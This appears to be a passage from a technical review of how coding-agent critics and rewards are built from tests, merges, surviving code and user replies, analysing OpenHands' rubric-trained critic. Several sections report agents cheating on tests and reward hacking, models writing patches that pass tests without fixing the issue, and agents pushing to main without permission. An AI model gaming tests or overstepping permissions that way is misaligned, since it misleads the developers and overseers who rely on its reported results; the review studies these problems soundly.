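| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The top agents have low cheating rates, so capable agents need not cheat often. We can't tell from these rates which training methods made the difference, because the developers' models differ in many other ways.

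A model's cheating rate also depends on the situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested six leading models without training them further. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. A rate near 1% in one set of scenarios therefore does not guarantee similar behaviour under a training reward.

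### What tests still do well

Most code that passes its tests in ordinary training data seems to do what the issue asked. Rajan examined 873 passing trajectories used to fine-tune an open coding agent, running each patch beside the original fix. In 19.4% of cases, the two behaved differently in a situation the issue described. Many differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering, and a language-model review judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong. The figures for two other training sets were 5.4% and 2.3%. No person checked these verdicts, and the method can miss errors.

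Such estimates vary widely with the method. On the DeepSWE benchmark, Rajan confirmed errors in 0.9% of the passing patches checked, whereas another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing runs. The two audits used different models, runs and standards of proof.

The error rate may also rise as agents improve. Rajan asked models to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the original fix for 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8% with the same prompt. Both models could see part of the original fix, and Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0% when Rajan withheld it. A policy in training isn't told to look for such patches, but it gets a reward whenever it writes one.

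It is less clear whether a small share of wrong rewards does much harm. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on short Python problems in which faulty passes changed performance on new problems by only 0.20 points. This result is reassuring about small, accidental gaps in tests, but it is weak evidence about long tasks where an agent can search for the answer, as in the Qwen Team's runs.

Developers can also repair a test once they find a mistake. For 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training set, Rajan's system produced a new test that accepted the original fix and rejected the wrong one. The system had to run the code to do this. When a language model judged whether new tests would block particular wrong patches, only 31 of the 61 positive verdicts that execution could settle were correct.

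Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with their office tasks, where the reward collapsed repeatedly, partly because a language model graded leniently. Training became stable after they added stricter execution checks, shortened the attempts and gave zero reward for malformed tool calls. The full training mixture raised one model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 70.2% to 79.0%.

A fair baseline for a learned critic is therefore a test-based reward with filtered tasks, repaired tests and a monitor for shortcuts. An unfiltered pass rate would be much easier to beat. A critic can add the most when judging qualities that can't be measured by running the code, such as readability.

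## Records of deployed agents: merges, surviving code and user replies

When people use a coding agent on their own projects, they merge or close its pull requests, delete some of its lines, reply to it, rate it, or return weeks later to fix a bug. Any of these recorded actions can serve as an outcome proxy. They reflect more than tests do, because the person had a real use for the code, but they also depend on much besides the code's quality.

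### Merges and rejections

A merge label becomes available when somebody decides whether to merge the pull request, which can take minutes or weeks. About 6% of the segments that Wang and colleagues collected to train their critic have one. The label records that the project accepted the final change, and every segment that contributed to the pull request gets the same label, even if a later segment replaced its code.

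A rejection is weak evidence of bad code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read a sample of 717 closed agent pull requests from popular GitHub projects, excluding those that only bots had reviewed. They traced 35.7% of the 353 rejections to a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests, and 31.2% to workflow reasons, such as duplicated work or an inactive pull request. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Even if bad code caused every unexplained rejection, nearly a third of rejections would still be wrong as labels of bad code.

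The reasons for rejection also differed between agents. Clear failures accounted for 47.8% of rejections for OpenAI's Codex but only 24.2% for Devin, so a comparison of the two agents' merge rates would partly measure how their users work. *VeeReview* (2026) summarises a study by Abujadallah and colleagues, which found that projects rejected 46.41% of agent-proposed fixes. The projects' reasons included faulty implementation, problems of relevance and problems with the agent's provider.

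Merging also depends on whether reviewers are available. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) sorts pull requests into merged, closed and still open. An open pull request has no outcome label yet, and counting it as a failure would penalise the agent because a maintainer was busy.

An agent can get credit for human repairs when its pull request is merged. In 7.7% of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, reviewers had added commits, and in another 7.7% the agent had revised its work after feedback. These repairs mostly concerned missing tests, build settings and project conventions. Rahman and colleagues found human changes more often in their audit of 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents. A person and the agent had both made substantive code changes in 21.8% of them, and a person had made all the substantive changes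 in another 6.2%.

Merges also depend on who submits the work. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) examined how 64 features of 40,214 pull requests related to whether projects merged them. Attributes of the submitter mattered most for both human and agent work. If a trajectory reveals who the user is, a critic trained on merges could learn to recognise trusted contributors.

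Some merges involve no human judgement of the code. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopt coding agents, so a merge in those projects may largely reflect another model's output.

### Code survival up to the merge

Code survival gives each segment its own score:

survival = lines from the segment's commits that remain in the final merged change ÷ all lines those commits added or modified

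Suppose a segment makes two commits. The first has 30 lines, of which 24 remain at the merge, and the second has 10 lines, of which none remain. Survival is (24 + 0) ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.6. The formula pools the lines, so the larger commit counts for more. Averaging the two commits' rates, 0.8 and 0, would give 0.4. With a merge label, this segment and every other segment in the pull request would count as successes.

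About 4% of segments are labelled, fewer than for merges, because Wang and colleagues had to trace each commit to the segment that produced it and left ambiguous cases unlabelled.

Survival counts every line equally, regardless of its importance. If an agent writes a 40-line fix with one wrong comparison and the developer corrects that line before merging, survival is 39/40, or 0.975, although the agent's version did not work. Conversely, if a user drops a feature and deletes sound code, survival falls to 0. A developer may also keep clumsy code because rewriting it would take too much effort. Survival is measured only up to the merge, so code that fails three months later keeps its high score.

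### How much agent code reaches a commit

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of real coding sessions that covers an earlier stage, when users decide what to commit. The sessions come from developers who installed a logging tool made by the company Entire and published their logs. The September 2026 release contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public projects. To trace the code, the researchers replayed each file edit in order, marked the lines the agent wrote, and checked which of them were in the commit.

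In SWE-chat, 59.4% of agent-written lines survived into commits. Users deleted 29.8%, and the agent itself rewrote 8.1% before the commit. Excluding the lines the agent rewrote raises the survival rate to 65.4%. Neither rate is comparable with Wang and colleagues' measure, which starts from committed lines and so leaves out lines the user never committed. In SWE-chat, those lines count against the agent.

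Most of the deleted code seems to have been truly discarded. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that 92 had not reappeared in the commit in any form.

The figure was 44.3% in the first release, in April. The rise to 59.4% doesn't show that agents improved, because the sample also changed. The number of projects more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%. The 44.3% and 59.4% figures both leave out many sessions. In the September release, the researchers could match lines to commits unambiguously in only 47.7% of sessions.

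A high survival rate can also mean that users checked the code less. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its lines survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where people and agents shared the writing. But a security scanner flagged 0.47 new problems per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in shared ones. Baumann and colleagues say the higher survival could reflect better-targeted code or less scrutiny. The security results make less scrutiny more plausible, but they aren't conclusive, because a single rule about build scripts produced a third of the findings and the two kinds of session may involve different projects.

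SWE-chat's *Coding Agent Interactions From Real Users in the Wild* (2026), a project page with data up to 4 September, reports that vibe coding rose from 18.3% of sessions in February to 52.6%. If users are checking code less, the survival labels used to train a critic will become more favourable even if the code does not improve.

### What the user writes next

The user's next message often arrives within minutes. Every segment except the last in each conversation has one, so these messages cover far more segments than merges do. Each message shows the user's first reaction to the result, before any hidden bug could appear.

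In SWE-chat, users pushed back in 45.7% of the analysed turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. The figure is 50.2% if turns in which the user interrupted the agent are included. All the analysed turns came from Claude Code sessions.

The Qwen Team found much less criticism in its own company's records. *The Verification Horizon* describes 125,528 trajectories from senior software engineers at the company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. A language model labelled 535,737 rounds, each made up of a user's message and the assistant's response. After the team excluded opening rounds, which can't contain feedback, 76.6% of the rest were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

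The labelling rules probably explain some of the difference between 45.7% and 20.0%. The Qwen Team told its model to choose "neutral" when a message was ambiguous. Baumann and colleagues told theirs to favour pushback if an unclear message contained words such as "wrong" or "broken", and they counted a user's change of requirements as a correction. The two studies also covered different users and agents. On 100 messages that people had also labelled, the SWE-chat model's pushback labels matched the human ones 79% of the time. A critic trained on such labels learns the labelling model's biases as well as the users' opinions.

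Negative replies are the easiest to interpret. The Qwen Team's model assigned 81.8% of its negative labels with high confidence, compared with only 18.7% of its neutral ones. It classified 56.6% of the complaints as being about errors in execution and 21.1% as being about misunderstood requests. Users can also blame an assistant that did exactly what they asked, so the model separately labeled whether each complaint was fair.

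A reply that doesn't judge the work is much harder to interpret. If an agent fixes the leap-day bug and the user replies, "Now add two-digit years," the user may have checked the fix and been satisfied, or may not have run it yet. They may even have found a mistake and corrected it by hand because that was quicker than explaining it. The Qwen Team thinks that users usually move straight to the next request when the work is right. Counting every neutral round as a success, along with the positive ones, gives the assistant a success rate of about 80%, while counting only the positive rounds gives 3.5%. The labels alone can't narrow that range. The team nevertheless trained models directly on the replies.

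### Ratings

Some products ask users to rate the agent's work, but Wang and colleagues say that users rarely give direct feedback. They also warn that a rating may reflect a surface impression or an accidental click, or may come before the user discovers a bug.

Even careful readers disagree about how well a session went. Two of the SWE-chat researchers independently scored 90 sessions from 0 to 100. Their agreement on the scores was 0.50, where 1 is perfect, but their rankings correlated at 0.76. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how to use the scale, which suggests that ratings are more reliable for ranking sessions than for measuring their absolute quality.

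A single score for a session can also hide the user's effort. A language model gave 87.5% of SWE-chat sessions at least 50 out of 100, although users pushed back in nearly half of the analysed turns. When a session ends well because the user corrected the agent five times, the score overstates its value to a developer who wanted to save time.

### Fixes and rewrites after the merge

Later fixes, reverts and rewrites come closest to showing whether the code was sound, but they take weeks or months to appear and exist only for merged code.

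Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for fixes within 30 days of a merge. They counted a later pull request in the same project as a candidate fix if it had a "fix" label and edited at least one of the same files. People and a language model then checked whether each candidate repaired the earlier change. Of the 4,505 merged agent pull requests that could be followed for the full 30 days, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had a verified one. If an automatic label marked every merge with a candidate fix as faulty, it would be wrong about four in five of those times.

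Verified fixes followed 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human merges from the same months. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes came within a week. The absence of a fix is weaker evidence than its presence, since a bug may go unnoticed for more than 30 days.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They report hazard ratios, which compare how quickly agents' lines and human lines get changed. A ratio above 1 means that agents' lines change sooner. The ratio for changes of any kind was 1.11, which was not significantly different from 1. For corrective changes, it was 1.49, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.12. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human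 lines. The ratio for reverts was 1.42, but reverts were too rare to give a clear answer, and the interval ran from 0.57 to 3.54.

Rahman and colleagues found a more favourable result for agents in *Will It Survive?*. When they weighted every pull request equally, the hazard ratio for changes of any kind was 0.83, meaning that agents' lines lasted longer, but the difference was not significant when they weighted every line equally instead.

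They illustrate the effect of weighting with an invented project that merges 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which the project reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, and nobody changes them. The share of human code that the project later changed is 91% if each line counts equally, but only 1% if each pull request does.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed the same code in 88 ways to find out how much such choices matter. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the choices changed the size of the difference from human code but almost never its direction. The results for Devin were much less stable. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code when they treated each line as independent, but only 3 did after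 allowing for the fact that lines in one project often change together. Comparisons within projects detected no difference.

The finding on corrective changes is also less certain than Xia and Miller's interval suggests. When Rahman and colleagues applied that study's design to their own data, the result depended on how they identified bug fixes. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels (0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), while language models reached about 0.7. Xia and Miller combined rules with a language model and reported agreement of 0.94, but they measured it on only 100 commits, all labelled by one of them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues provide better evidence that agent merges need more repair, because they checked whether each fix addressed the earlier change.

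Another weakness of long-term survival as a training label is that it depends heavily on where the code is. In *Will It Survive?*, a file's size and recent changes predicted with an AUC of 0.78 whether somebody would later modify the agent's code, compared with only 0.70 for the code itself. A critic trained on this outcome could do fairly well by learning which files change often, but that would not help it choose between two attempts at the same bug.

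### Work that never gets a label

Merge and survival labels exist only for work that reached a pull request, and users are less likely to submit work they can see is bad. Suppose an agent completes 100 segments, half of them good, and its users submit 20 good ones and 5 bad ones. Then 80% of the labelled work is good, compared with 50% of all the work. The five bad segments each looked good enough to submit, so the training data for a critic would contain very few obvious failures.

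Statisticians call such labels "missing not at random" because the chance that a label is missing depends on the outcome it would have recorded. Collecting more of the same records makes the 80% estimate more precise but does not correct its bias. User replies can help, since a user who abandons a segment may say why, but some users close the window without replying.

SWE-chat has the same gap, because a session leaves no public log if the user throws away all of the agent's work. Nobody knows what share of sessions is missing for this reason, but Baumann and colleagues estimated how much it could matter. The sessions they captured had an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If the missing sessions made up 10% of all sessions and scored zero, the average would be 65.9. If they made up 30%, it would be 51.2.

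Some useful work, such as explaining a confusing module, produces no code and so gets no survival label. In SWE-chat, 18.2% of prompts asked the agent to explain existing code or behaviour, and in 25.0% of sessions people wrote all the committed code themselves.

Selection also affects how a critic is tested. All 1,547 segments in Wang and colleagues' real-world test set have a merge label, compared with about 5% of their training segments. Results on that set therefore cover only work that reached a pull request, a small and probably better-than-average part of what the agent did.

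The comparisons of agent and human code after merging share this limit. If maintainers are stricter with agents than with colleagues, the agent code they merge will be better than agent code in general.

### Why the records do not establish cause

Deployment records can show how often events happen in real use and which ones tend to occur together. For instance, they are good evidence that users, at least developers who publish their logs, discard a large share of agents' code, but much weaker evidence about why they discard it.

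Xia and Miller found that agents' lines changed sooner, relative to human lines, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. This relative rate of change was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. Skipping review may let faulty code through, but projects that skip review may also have weaker tests or tighter deadlines. The six project characteristics in their model together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

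The higher odds of a follow-up fix are similarly hard to interpret, because developers may give agents different tasks from the ones they keep for themselves. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues removed many other differences by comparing agents and people within the same projects. A trial could separate the possible explanations by randomly assigning similar tasks to agents or people, or by randomly choosing which pull requests get a human review.

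A correlation may be enough for choosing between finished attempts, but basing a training reward on it is riskier. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 33,000 agent pull requests in which the unmerged ones had larger changes. If small changes get merged more often because they come from easier tasks, a policy rewarded for predicted merges could learn to make smaller changes, for example by leaving out part of the fix.

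## How a critic is built from production records

Production records, which come from real use of an agent, contain few outcome labels, and most of those labels describe work that someone thought good enough to submit. Wang and colleagues trained a critic on production records from the open-source coding agent OpenHands. They gave every segment a second set of labels, which describe what the agent did wrong and how the user reacted. Two of the four researchers work at the company behind OpenHands. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes an earlier critic that learned from test results alone.

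### Cutting logs into segments

The raw log lists calls to a language model, with the time, input and output of each. An agent normally resends the conversation with every call, so each entry starts with the same messages as the one before. Wang and colleagues sort the entries by time and look for breaks in this pattern, which occur, for instance, when the software condenses a long conversation into a summary. A change in the agent's tools also counts as a break. Between breaks, a segment ends when the agent calls a tool named "finish". In the rare cases where the log lacks that call, the agent's final written answer marks the end. The 38,241 conversations in the data yield 151,837 segments, or about four per conversation.

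### Linking commits to segments

A commit is a saved set of changes with its own 40-character identifier. When an agent makes one, the version-control program git prints a confirmation containing at least the start of the identifier. Wang and colleagues search the logged tool outputs for these confirmations, for the messages git prints when it brings in existing commits, and for notes that credit OpenHands as co-author. They then match the identifiers against the pull request's list of commits.

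Leaving ambiguous cases unlabelled keeps wrong links out, but it also affects which work gets a label. If a developer reads the agent's edits and commits them by hand, the agent's log usually contains no confirmation. The labelled segments may therefore underrepresent users who check the code most carefully.

To measure survival, the researchers check whether each line that a commit added or modified appears unchanged in the same file in the final merged change. If the developer renames a variable or moves a function to another file, the affected lines count as lost, although their logic is still there.

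| | Training | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 37,855 | 386 | 38,241 |
| Segments | 150,290 | 1,547 | 151,837 |
| Segments with a survival label | 4,266 | 1,083 | 5,349 (4%) |
| Segments with a merge label | 8,203 | 1,547 | 9,750 (6%) |

### The 24 rubric features

To find behaviours worth labelling, Wang and colleagues sampled real conversations, as well as agent runs on SWE-Gym, a set of test-scored training tasks similar to SWE-bench. They asked two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which patterns distinguished successful from unsuccessful work. Experts then merged overlapping suggestions, split broad ones and refined the definitions until the list stopped changing. The final list has 24 features in three groups.

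| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Agent's behaviour (13) | Misunderstood the goal; ignored an instruction; studied the existing code too little; did not ask about an unclear request; misused tools or setup; repeated a failed action at least three times; tested too little; debugged too little; left the work incomplete; mismanaged files; added unrequested features (scope creep); took risky actions without permission; other |
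| User's reply (9) | Overall sentiment; restates the request; corrects a detail; changes direction; asks for a commit, push or pull request; complains of slowness or excess; shows frustration; asks to undo or remove work; other |
| Infrastructure (2) | Outside failure; failure that the agent's earlier actions caused |

All are yes-or-no questions except sentiment, which can be positive, negative or neutral.

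The o3 model labelled every segment. For each yes-or-no feature, it gave an answer and a short rationale with evidence from the log, and OpenHands' published annotation code stores each answer with its rationale. The instructions classify a user reply such as "Use DESC not ASC" as a correction, because the agent had the right goal but got a detail wrong, and "Also handle time zones" as a change of direction, because the user has added a requirement. If no user replied, o3 filled in a shorter form without the questions about replies.

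The instructions tell o3 to answer "no" when in doubt, which should limit false alarms. But they also describe the task as working out what went wrong, which assumes that something did. In the test data, o3 marked 40.1% of segments for ignoring an instruction, 24.2% for too little testing and 21.9% for scope creep.

### Hiding the outcome from the annotator

Wang and colleagues never show o3 whether a pull request was merged or how much of its code survived. If o3's input included the fact that a project had rejected a change, o3 might look harder for faults and mark the work as incomplete. The outcome would then influence the rubric labels, and any link between the two would be partly circular.

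The protection is incomplete because o3 reads the user's next message. A user who writes "undo that migration" has already revealed part of the outcome, since the removed code won't survive. The message can also influence the labels for the agent's own behaviour. For example, o3 may notice that the agent misunderstood a request only because the user complained.

The researchers define a segment as ending before the user's reply, so the critic has to predict the reply's features from the agent's work alone.

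### The training objective

The critic starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, and has an added output layer that gives probabilities for success and for the rubric features. It reads at most 64,000 tokens (word fragments) and drops the oldest text when a segment is longer. One segment in ten exceeds 69,000 tokens, so the critic misses the beginning of at least a tenth of segments. The missing text may include the user's original request, which the critic needs to judge whether the agent followed it.

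Wang and colleagues describe the objective in words, as jointly predicting the outcome and the rubric features. Written as a formula, it is a masked sum:

loss = m × outcome loss + λ × Σₖ mₖ × rubric lossₖ

Here m is 1 if the segment has an outcome label and 0 otherwise, and mₖ is defined the same way for the label on rubric feature k. A segment without a pull request therefore still trains the critic through its rubric labels. The number λ sets how much the rubrics count relative to the outcome.

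OpenHands' page for the released model gives the loss as binary cross-entropy (BCE), the negative logarithm of the probability the critic gave to the correct answer. If the critic gives a 0.8 probability that the agent tested too little and o3 answered "yes", the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If o3 answered "no", the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The released critic has 25 rubric outputs instead of the paper's 24, and its page does not explain the extra one.

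Neither the paper nor the model page gives a value for λ. The public code covers only the annotation step, and the dependencies listed by All-Hands-AI's *Critic Rubrics* include no library for training a model. The value of λ matters because rubric labels far outnumber outcome labels. Every training segment has at least the 15 features about the agent and the infrastructure, and there are more than 270 rubric terms for every outcome term. If each term in the sum counted equally, the critic would mostly learn to imitate o3.

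About half of the outcome labels for the survival-trained critic come from tests rather than from production. The production data supply 4,266 survival labels, and Wang and colleagues added 4,238 SWE-Gym runs whose success labels come from tests.

The final version of the critic comes from training step 9,658. The production training set and the SWE-Gym runs together contain 154,528 segments, exactly enough for 9,658 batches of 16, which strongly suggests that training made a single pass through the data at that batch size. Outcome labels are so rare that each batch would contain fewer than one on average, and about 40% of randomly mixed batches would contain none.

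### Three ways to use a survival of 0.6

Survival is the fraction of a segment's lines that survived, but success is usually recorded as yes or no. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of training a critic on this fraction. "BCE-floor" counts a segment as a success only if every line survived, and "BCE-round" counts it as a success if at least half did. The third method, regression, trains the critic to predict the fraction itself and penalises the squared error.

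Suppose 60% of a segment's lines survive. The table gives the label under each rule and the loss for a critic that predicts 0.9 or 0.2.

| Rule | Label | Loss at 0.9 | Loss at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCE-floor | 0 | 2.30 | 0.22 |
| BCE-round | 1 | 0.11 | 1.61 |
| Regression | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The floor rule lowers the critic's prediction, and the rounding rule raises it. All three rules agree when everything or nothing survives. For a separate experiment, the researchers counted 3,673 segments in which everything survived. These make up at least two-thirds of the labelled segments, so the choice of rule affects at most a third of the labels. Regression losses are on a different scale, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

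The floor rule is biased against large changes, because they rarely survive untouched. If each line had a 99% chance of surviving, independently of the others, a 10-line change would survive completely about 90% of the time and a 100-line change only 37% of the time. Real lines are not independent, but large changes are still less likely to survive completely. A critic trained this way may learn to prefer small changes, even when the task needs a large one. Rounding avoids most of this problem, but it treats a segment that lost half its lines the same as one that lost none. Regression preserves differences in how much survived, including some that may mean little, such as a few lines lost to reformatting. The floor rule nevertheless produced the critic that best predicted survival.

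### Why many rubric labels can help a few outcome labels

The segments average 38,000 tokens. A 4-billion-parameter critic can find a huge number of patterns in texts that long, and with only a few thousand outcome labels, many will match success by chance. For example, it might learn that segments with a certain style of closing message tend to survive, because one popular coding model wrote that way while users were merging a lot of its code.

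Rubric labels give the critic something more specific to learn from every segment. To predict whether o3 would mark the testing as insufficient, the critic has to detect when an agent ran the tests and what they covered. The success output uses the same internal features, so the critic needs the few outcome labels only to learn how much each feature matters. Learning to weigh a couple of dozen behaviours takes far fewer examples than learning from raw logs what those behaviours are.

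Rubrics also help the critic detect bad work that nobody submitted. When a user gives up on a segment, it has no merge or survival label, but o3 can still label the failed attempts. But those segments don't directly train the success output, so the selection problem in the outcome labels remains.

The extra labels help only if the behaviours they mark are related to success. Otherwise, the labels train the critic to describe segments in ways that don't help it predict the outcome.

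### Do the rubrics measure success?

To check, Wang and colleagues compared the success rate of segments where o3 detected a feature with that of segments where it did not. On the two benchmarks, SWE-bench and SWE-Gym, success means passing the tests. In production, it means either a merge or survival of at least half the lines. The researchers plot those two production outcomes separately, but their full table has a single production column, and they don't specify which outcome it uses. The figures below come from that table and are differences in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that remained statistically significant after correcting for testing many features.

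| Feature | Production | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | +1 | −21* | −21* |
| Insufficient testing | −1 | −21* | −14* |
| Insufficient debugging | +2 | −18* | −15* |
| Insufficient analysis | −4* | −15* | −15* |
| Misunderstood intention | −5* | −25* | −16* |
| Loops (repeated failed actions) | +6* | −20* | −19* |
| File management errors | +6* | −2 | −3 |
| Risky actions | +5* | +19 | 0 |
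| Scope creep | +4* | −2 | −5* |

On the benchmarks, runs with the main agent faults succeed much less often. SWE-Gym runs helped inspire the rubric, which partly explains the strong correlation there, but the correlation is just as strong on SWE-bench. In production, it almost disappears. Of the 13 agent-fault features, eight are associated with slightly better outcomes, and four of those associations are statistically significant. Only two features are associated with significantly worse outcomes.

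This doesn't fit the researchers' summary that the same issues "generally remain negatively associated with success" in production. The mismatch remains even if the summary refers only to the four faults they highlight on the benchmarks (incomplete implementation, insufficient testing, insufficient debugging and insufficient analysis). Two of those four have positive differences in production, and only insufficient analysis has a significant negative one. The summary may fit the production outcome that the table leaves out.

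OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) calls the rubrics "predictive of real outcomes". This is true in the narrow sense that several features are statistically related to the outcome. But a fault that correlates with success can help a critic predict the outcome even though it doesn't measure failure.

Wang and colleagues merge each feature's results from production and the two benchmarks into one p-value, which hides disagreements between them. Their method gives most weight to the smallest p-value and ignores the direction of the effect. Loops, for example, get a combined p-value below 0.001, although they are associated with failure on the benchmarks and success in production. The researchers single out the first five features in the table as the most predictive, but three of them have no significant link to production outcomes.

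The small positive differences are also uncertain. The significance test treats segments as independent, but segments from one conversation often share a pull request and therefore a merge label. The 1,547 test segments come from only 386 conversations. If the data behind the table are similarly grouped, the true margins of error could be about twice as wide, and the six-point advantage for loops could be due to chance. The near-zero result for incomplete work is more reliable because it is based on 1,681 flagged segments. Even if its margin of error doubled to about six points, it would still rule out a 21-point drop.

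### Why the link might disappear

Wang and colleagues point to noisy labels and the difficulty of crediting one segment among many. Noise would weaken the link. If a share of the outcome labels were wrong at random, each difference would shrink by twice that share. About 45% of the labels would have to be wrong to reduce a 21-point drop to 2 points, and even a perfect critic would then have an AUC of only about 0.55. The best critic reached 0.69 on survival, so random noise can't be the whole explanation. It also would not turn a negative difference into a positive one.

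A more plausible explanation is that users get incomplete work repaired. An agent that leaves work incomplete fails a benchmark, but in production the user can ask it to finish, and the project then merges the result. The segment that left the work incomplete gets the same merge label as the one that finished it, and its code may survive in full. The frustration figures support this explanation. Segments after which the user complained had a success rate one point higher than the others, which is no real difference. Frustration is fairly easy to recognise in a message, so the problem is more likely that merges and surviving code don't reflect the trouble a user went through to get them.

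Selection could even reverse the correlation between a behavior and success. In a hypothetical set of 100 segments with loops and 100 without, users abandon 80 of the looping segments and submit 20, of which 16 succeed. They abandon only 20 of the others and submit 80, of which 60 succeed. Among submitted segments, the success rate is 80% with loops and 75% without. Across all 200 segments, however, the 100 with loops produce 16 successes and the 100 without produce 60.

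The kind of task matters too. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 benchmark tasks. A given agent's failed runs tend to be longer than its successful ones, because hard tasks make every agent work longer. Among agents attempting the same task, however, those that did more work succeeded more often. Loops in production could similarly be a sign of long, important tasks that users were determined to finish. Testing this would require comparing segments from similar tasks, which the table does not do.

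For some features, the fault may improve the measured outcome. The rubric's examples of risky actions include pushing code to the main branch without permission, which puts the code into the project directly. Unnecessary files count as file management errors, but all their lines survive if nobody deletes them before the merge. In these cases, o3 could correctly identify a fault in work that the outcome label wrongly marks as good.

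The remaining possibility is that o3 often mislabels production segments. Results in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) make this plausible. The study used GPT-5.4 to find conflicts between developers and agents in 20,574 real sessions. The model produced 29,896 records but kept only 53.9% of them after a second check. Recurring mistakes included flagging behaviour that the model rated as poor but the developer had not objected to, and blaming the agent without seeing the relevant files. Two experts judged 93% of a sample of the remaining records to be genuine. Wang and colleagues used a single pass without a second check, although they did instruct o3 to give evidence.

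Models apply some labels for agent behaviour much more reliably than others. In *CooperBench* (2026), human experts agreed with a model's diagnosis of failures in 48 of 50 runs. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a person and a model labelled 56 steps for activities such as planning and reasoning. Their agreement in four of the categories ranged from 0.11 to 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People also disagree with each other. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports agreement of 0.66 on the same scale between two rounds of human labelling of agent failures.

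Poor labels alone could explain the pattern only if errors were much more common in production than on the benchmarks, where o3's labels tracked success well. They may be, since real requests are vaguer and depend more on context outside the log. But repair and selection don't require that assumption, and they can also explain positive differences. Having experts grade a random sample of segments, including abandoned ones, would help to separate the explanations. If they found that incomplete segments contained worse work, the problem would be mainly in the outcome labels.

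### Agreement with o3, not with people

The critic reproduces o3's labels fairly well, with a mean AUC of 0.78 across the 15 features about the agent and the infrastructure. This average excludes features about the user's reply. The AUC is 0.94 for loops, which are easy to spot in a log, 0.70 for ignored instructions and 0.66 for misuse of tools. A catch-all category for other faults scored 0.47, but it had only 13 examples. Wang and colleagues say the sample was the 1,547 test segments, but the counts for individual features imply about 3,550.

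The AUC of 0.78 measures the critic's agreement with o3, the model that labeled the data. If o3 marked every unrequested comment as scope creep, a critic that did the same would get a high AUC even if no developer minded the comments. The researchers likewise describe the figure as a measure of consistency, not of human-verified correctness, and they report no comparison between o3's labels and human ones.

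The distinction matters in practice because OpenHands shows the critic's rubric predictions to agents as they work. OpenHands' *Critic (Experimental)* describes an optional mode in which the critic can send finished work back to the agent, up to three times by default, if the predicted chance of success is below 60% or the predicted chance of any single fault is above 75%. In the guide's example, work with a 70% predicted chance of success goes back because the critic predicts an 82% chance of insufficient testing. In production, that fault lowered the success rate by only one point, which is indistinguishable from zero. The extra round is worthwhile if poor testing does harm that merges and survival don't measure, but mostly wasted if o3's standard for testing is stricter than users need.

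## Offline tests of the outcome-trained critic

Wang and colleagues tested their critic offline by having it score records of finished work, so no user acted on its scores. One set of records was the 1,547 production segments they had kept out of training, where success means a merge or surviving code. The other was eight attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where success means passing tests. The same agent made all eight attempts, four running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four running Claude Opus 4.5. The critic has a modest ability to predict survival, and it picks passing attempts more often than chance, but much of its advantage in picking may come from choosing one model's attempts more often.

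### Training on benchmark runs alone

To test whether production data was needed, Wang and colleagues trained a critic only on SWE-Gym runs. On production segments, its AUC was 0.48 for merges and 0.45 for survival. OpenHands describes these scores as worse than random, but it is safer to conclude that the critic had no skill. In test sets of this size, chance alone can move an AUC by about 0.035 in either direction, and by perhaps twice that because many segments come from the same conversation.

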